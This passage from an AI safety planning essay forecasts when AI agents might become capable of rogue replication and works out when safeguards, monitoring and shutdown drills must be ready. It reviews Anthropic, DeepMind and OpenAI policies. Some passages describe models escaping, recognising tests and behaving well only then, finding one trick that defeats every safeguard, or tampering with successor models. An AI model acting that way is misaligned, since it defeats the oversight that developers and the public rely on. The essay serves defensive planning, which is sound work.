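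The case for widening the range is stronger, particularly for the steps between a test score and a dangerous event. The errors about horizons were small when converted to calendar time. The difference between 24 and 40 hours is 0.7 doublings, or less than three months at the faster pace. But the milestone dates moved by more than a year, partly because the authors changed their minds about how capable an AI would need to be. Greenblatt's error about easily checked tasks was a factor of five, or more than two doublings. Cotra suspects that very long projects may mostly be collections of shorter ones. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any length, and a forecast that requires a much longer horizon would be far too late.

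Developer B can compare the two corrections. In the table, widening means raising the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait from 0.35 to 0.6.

| Correction to B's forecast | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | August 2028 | December 2029 | April 2032 | 0.1% |
| Widen the range | January 2028 | December 2029 | December 2034 | 3% |
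| Move the median a year earlier | January 2028 | December 2028 | June 2030 | 2% |
| Both | September 2027 | December 2028 | April 2032 | 12% |

Widening the range and moving the median have the same effect on the 5th percentile, but moving the median also rules out most dates after mid-2030, which no past error justifies. Doing both gives an arrival within a year about four times the probability that widening alone does. B's revisions would probably fail the test, so it should widen its range now. It should move the median only if it can name an input that was wrong.

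## Planning for an early arrival

Developer A now has to decide when the safeguards that will replace its inability argument must be ready. Suppose that, after all its corrections, the company's forecast for rogue replication has a median of 24 months from now, in December 2028, and a 5th percentile of nine months, in September 2027. (The waiting time is lognormal, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale.)

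### Choosing a readiness date

Let E be the loss from each month the safeguards are ready too early, and L the loss from each month they are late.

Suppose the company considers postponing its readiness date by a month, and let p be the probability that the event will have happened by then. If it has, the extra month costs L. If it hasn't, the company saves E. Postponing is worthwhile as long as pL is less than (1 − p)E, so the best date is the one at which the two are equal:

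p = E/(E + L)

If a late month costs 19 times as much as an early one, p is 1/20, and the company should be ready by the 5th percentile. (Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing the demand.)

A rough estimate of the costs is enough to use the rule. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers count losses above $1 billion from a single incident as severe harm. Suppose finished safeguards cost Developer A $2 million for each month they sit unused, and a dangerous model without safeguards has a 4% chance per month of causing a $1 billion loss. Each month the safeguards are late then costs $40 million on average, 20 times as much as each month they are early. This estimate leaves out deaths and losses above $1 billion, so the true ratio could be much higher.

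The company then subtracts its lead time, which is how long a safeguard takes to prepare, from the decision to start until the company can rely on it. With a lead time of 12 months, the forecast gives these starting dates:

| Cost of a late month, as a multiple of an early one | Be ready by | Which is | Start work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50th percentile | In 24 months | In 12 months |
| 3 | 25th percentile | In 16 months | In 4 months |
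| 9 | 10th percentile | In 11 months | 1 month ago |
| 19 | 5th percentile | In 9 months | 3 months ago |
| 99 | 1st percentile | In 6 months | 6 months ago |

At a ratio of 19, Developer A should have started three months ago. If it starts today, it will be ready in December 2027, with a 12% chance that the event comes first. In those cases it would spend an average of about three months without working safeguards. The exact ratio doesn't matter much to the decision, because anyone who thinks being a month late is more than about seven times as bad as being a month early should start now.

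The next table gives the average cost of different readiness dates at a ratio of 19, measured in months of early preparation.

| Ready in | Chance that the event comes first | Average months early | Average months late | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | 5% | 19.8 | 0.1 | 21.5 |
| 12 months | 12% | 17.0 | 0.3 | 23.5 |
| 18 months | 31% | 12.3 | 1.6 | 43.5 |
| 24 months | 50% | 8.8 | 4.1 | 86.7 |

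Developer A has missed the best starting date, but this adds little to its average loss if it starts now. Waiting another six months would nearly double that loss, and aiming for the median date would almost quadruple it.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the harm from being late grows steadily each month, but some harms don't depend on the length of the delay. Safeguards that arrive in a model's second week can't bring it back if it escaped in its first. If being late does a fixed amount of harm K, however short the delay, the company should be ready when the chance of the event happening in the next month, given that it hasn't happened yet, reaches E/K.

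If K equals 100 months of early preparation, that monthly chance is 1%, and the forecast reaches it in about six and a half months. If K equals 1,000 months, the readiness date is three and a half months away. With a 12-month lead time, Developer A would miss both dates even if it started now. But the event involves Developer A's own models, so it can postpone the event by not training or using more capable ones until the safeguards work. For irreversible harms, a developer therefore needs a condition for going ahead as well as a schedule.

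The earliest percentiles also depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which the data can't determine. Suppose Developer A keeps the same median and the same middle half of the distribution but gives its forecast fatter tails, using a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom for the logarithm of the wait instead of a normal distribution. The 5th percentile moves from nine months to seven, and the 1st percentile from six months to two. Yet the chance that the event comes within 12 months rises only from 12% to 14%. Developer A should therefore rely more on the chance that the event comes before its preparations can be ready than on the exact date of an extreme percentile.

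Lead times are uncertain too. If the 12 months is a median, with a 90% range of six to 24 months, the chance that the event comes before the safeguard is ready rises from 12% to 17%. The chance is higher still if several safeguards are needed, because all of them must be finished. If three independent projects each have this range, the median time until all three are finished is about 17 months.

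Developers have published little evidence about how long safeguards take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer can notice a growing risk and respond within one month, but calls this figure an arbitrary stand-in. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides one of the few public examples. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success and set a target date of January 1, 2027. It finished on October 6, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. One success can't establish a typical lead time, especially as Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind. Developer A should still keep the same kind of record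 for each of its own projects.

### Dates or triggers

A developer could start work when a trigger is met, such as a model reaching a certain time horizon, instead of on a fixed date. The developer can then respond to unexpectedly fast progress without anyone having to forecast it. But the trigger works only when someone runs the test, and models keep improving between tests.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means the frontier time horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months. If the pace doubled, the horizon would grow tenfold in the same period. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a reason to plan for the faster pace, even though time horizons don't yet show it.

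| Time between tests | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth if the pace doubles (1.8 months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

The trigger has to leave room for growth between tests and during the lead time. With six-monthly tests and a 12-month lead time, capabilities could grow for 18 months after a model just misses the trigger before safeguards are finished. That is five doublings, or 32-fold growth. If the danger begins at a work-month (167 hours), the trigger should be set at about five hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 had reached by November 2025. If the pace doubled, the trigger should be set at ten minutes.

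Triggers suit safeguards that a company can put in place quickly. Suppose Developer A has already built a system to monitor its agents and needs only a month to switch it on everywhere. If it tests every three months, the horizon could grow 2.2-fold before the monitoring is running. To allow for a twofold measurement error too, it should set the trigger at about 39 hours, roughly GPT-6 Astra's current horizon. The company should therefore set dates for slow work, such as building the monitor and researching new methods, and use triggers for fast steps, such as turning the monitor on or taking away a model's permissions.

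A trigger also fails if the test stops giving clear results. In August, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it had not reached its research threshold. Developer A could decide in advance that an unclear result counts as reaching the trigger. Otherwise, it might be reassured by a test that can no longer rule out danger.

A company may also avoid announcing that it has reached a trigger if acting on it would be expensive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, higher thresholds would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. A fixed date leaves less room for this because nobody has to judge whether it has arrived, although a company can still move the date. Developer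 A can protect against more kinds of failure by using both, starting each piece of work on its planned date or when a model reaches the trigger, whichever comes first.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous threshold, with tests every three months. In October 2024, the company changed the testing interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the initial training. It explained that testing every three months had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for bringing out a model's abilities.

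Unlike a calendar interval, a limit based on effective compute adapts to the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, or less than four months at double the pace.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. It instead required models to be "sufficiently far away" from each threshold, which leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

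Even at the normal pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows sixfold in about ten months, so the sixfold buffer would not have covered Developer A's lead time.

The 2024 revision also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could replicate on their own. Anthropic instead made this ability a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and speed up preparation. The benchmark for autonomy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That range includes the five-hour trigger calculated above, so it was a reasonable place to start preparing for a danger that begins with tasks that take a work-month. The current policy has no such checkpoint before its research threshold, though Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that adding earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

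Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the information in the previous one could be seven months old, enough time for the horizon to grow almost fourfold. To limit this gap, the company also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

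Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. According to its outside reviewers, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This assumption is safe only if capabilities grow by less than the gap between the two levels before the next test. The reviewers recommend that a developer justify how long its safety case remains valid and state what behaviour would invalidate it. They point out that the company is actively trying to improve some abilities that would undermine its argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because these also make products more useful.

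Some developers act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic declared its research threshold met on the basis of expected progress, and OpenAI acted on early evidence about its Astra model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments on August 7. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed 25 days later, on September 1, that the model met the threshold.

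OpenAI has also paused work because its safeguards fell short. After a security incident in summer 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause shows that a company can stop quickly, but because it came after the harm, it isn't evidence that a company will stop before harm occurs.

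Outside reviewers can check whether a developer is preparing soon enough, but their findings often arrive late. METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August report on November 5, almost four months after July 15, the date the report covered. At the current pace, the frontier horizon would have doubled in that time. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but requires a full review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A developer preparing for an early arrival would want the review before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.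 This should shorten the delay if Anthropic lets them publish promptly.

### What replaces an inability argument

Anthropic's safety case already relies only partly on its models' inability to do harm. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about models that might act against the company's wishes. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Most of the others concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether the company would stop them in time. The report calls hidden, severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but finds it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed.

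Several imperfect arguments can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of sabotage attempts. One attempt in a thousand gets past all three if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if the same trick defeats every safeguard. A more capable model is more likely to find such a trick, and it might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

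OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that access limits and monitoring become much harder to rely on once models exceed human ability in software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems that constrain them.

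Developer A's safeguards will therefore have to work against stronger models than today's. In the 12 months it needs to prepare them, the frontier horizon would grow tenfold at the current pace, from 40 hours to 400. The company should test its safeguards against skilled people working with its best models, because together they come closer to what a future model could do alone. It also needs to forecast when each safeguard will stop working and apply the readiness rule again to whatever replaces it.

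### Objections to planning on the early tail

A plan built around the 5th percentile will usually look like a false alarm. In the worked case, the event comes after the readiness date 19 times out of 20, and the company is ready almost 20 months early on average. Staff and investors may lose patience, and the money spent on preparing early might have paid for better safeguards later. The rule includes the direct costs but leaves out the loss of trust. Developer A can reduce that loss by publishing its probabilities in advance, so that people don't mistake a 5% chance of the event for a prediction that it will happen.

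Some precautions also disrupt a company's work less than they seem to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power it gave to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers gave more to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The company therefore lost little computing power, but the restrictions also slowed its research as a whole less than the 59% drop suggests.

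OpenAI's new monitoring continually uses extra computing power, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If all of a company's work needed that much extra, and its computing power tripled every year as in Anthropic's example, two months of growth would make up the difference. This is a serious disadvantage in a close race but a small one compared with the harm the monitoring is meant to prevent.

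Competition is a harder problem. If Developer A slows down and its rivals don't, the dangerous model may arrive on almost the same date, at a less careful company. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

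The objection is a much stronger argument against pausing than against preparing. A developer that starts building safeguards a year early can keep training models in the meantime, and is less likely to need a pause later. Williams and Freund accept that competition limits what one company can promise, but argue that Anthropic could still have committed to more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

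Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of waiting. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed common safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check. Developer A can't count on such rules arriving before the 5th percentile of its forecast, which is nine months away.

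Forecasts also swing, and a company that reorganises its safety work after every update will finish very little. Suppose Developer A starts now, and in March 2027 a new forecast moves the median to 36 months away, with the same spread. The new 5th percentile is 13.5 months away and only nine months of work remain, so the company could pause for four and a half months and still finish by then. But if the forecast then returned to its original dates, the safeguards wouldn't be ready until April 2028. By the original forecast, the chance of the event happening before they were ready would be about 26%, instead of 12% without the pause.

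Developer A could limit this damage by bringing its planning dates forward as soon as a forecast becomes earlier, but postponing them only if the later forecast holds for two or three quarterly updates. If the later forecast is right, the company will have prepared a few months earlier than necessary. The rule needs an exception for clear mistakes, such as a fault in a test, which the company can correct at once.

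### Preparations worth making under every date

Some preparations are worthwhile even if rogue replication is ten years away, because they also protect against ordinary failures. A review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives two examples, neither involving AI or deception. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Limiting how much damage one change can do, and requiring a second approval for the most sensitive systems, would help against employees' carelessness now as well as any dangerous model that emerges later.

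Developer A should also test its safeguards while its models are still too weak to cause severe harm. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both with and without their safeguards, even when they lack the dangerous ability, partly to learn whether the safeguards will hold as models improve. If a safeguard fails at this stage, the failure does little harm and the company still has time to fix it.

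Developer A could also practise stopping every agent on a quiet weekend, to measure how long it takes and find out which essential systems fail without them. When OpenAI shut down part of its training system in July, teams had to reorganise their work around the new restrictions. If stopping the agents takes three days, the company can't rely on a shutdown to contain a model that might escape in one.

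A company should choose outside reviewers and agree on their access before it urgently needs their review, because they need time to learn how the company works. The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, a small expense for a frontier developer. The expensive measures can wait for a date or a trigger. These include monitoring every agent at full strength, defending against the most capable governments, and pausing the training of new models. Developer A can design and test the monitoring now and postpone most of the running cost.

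Record-keeping should start immediately. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. If a developer discovers in 2028 that a model has been tampering with its successors, it will need records from 2027 to learn when the tampering began and which models it affected.
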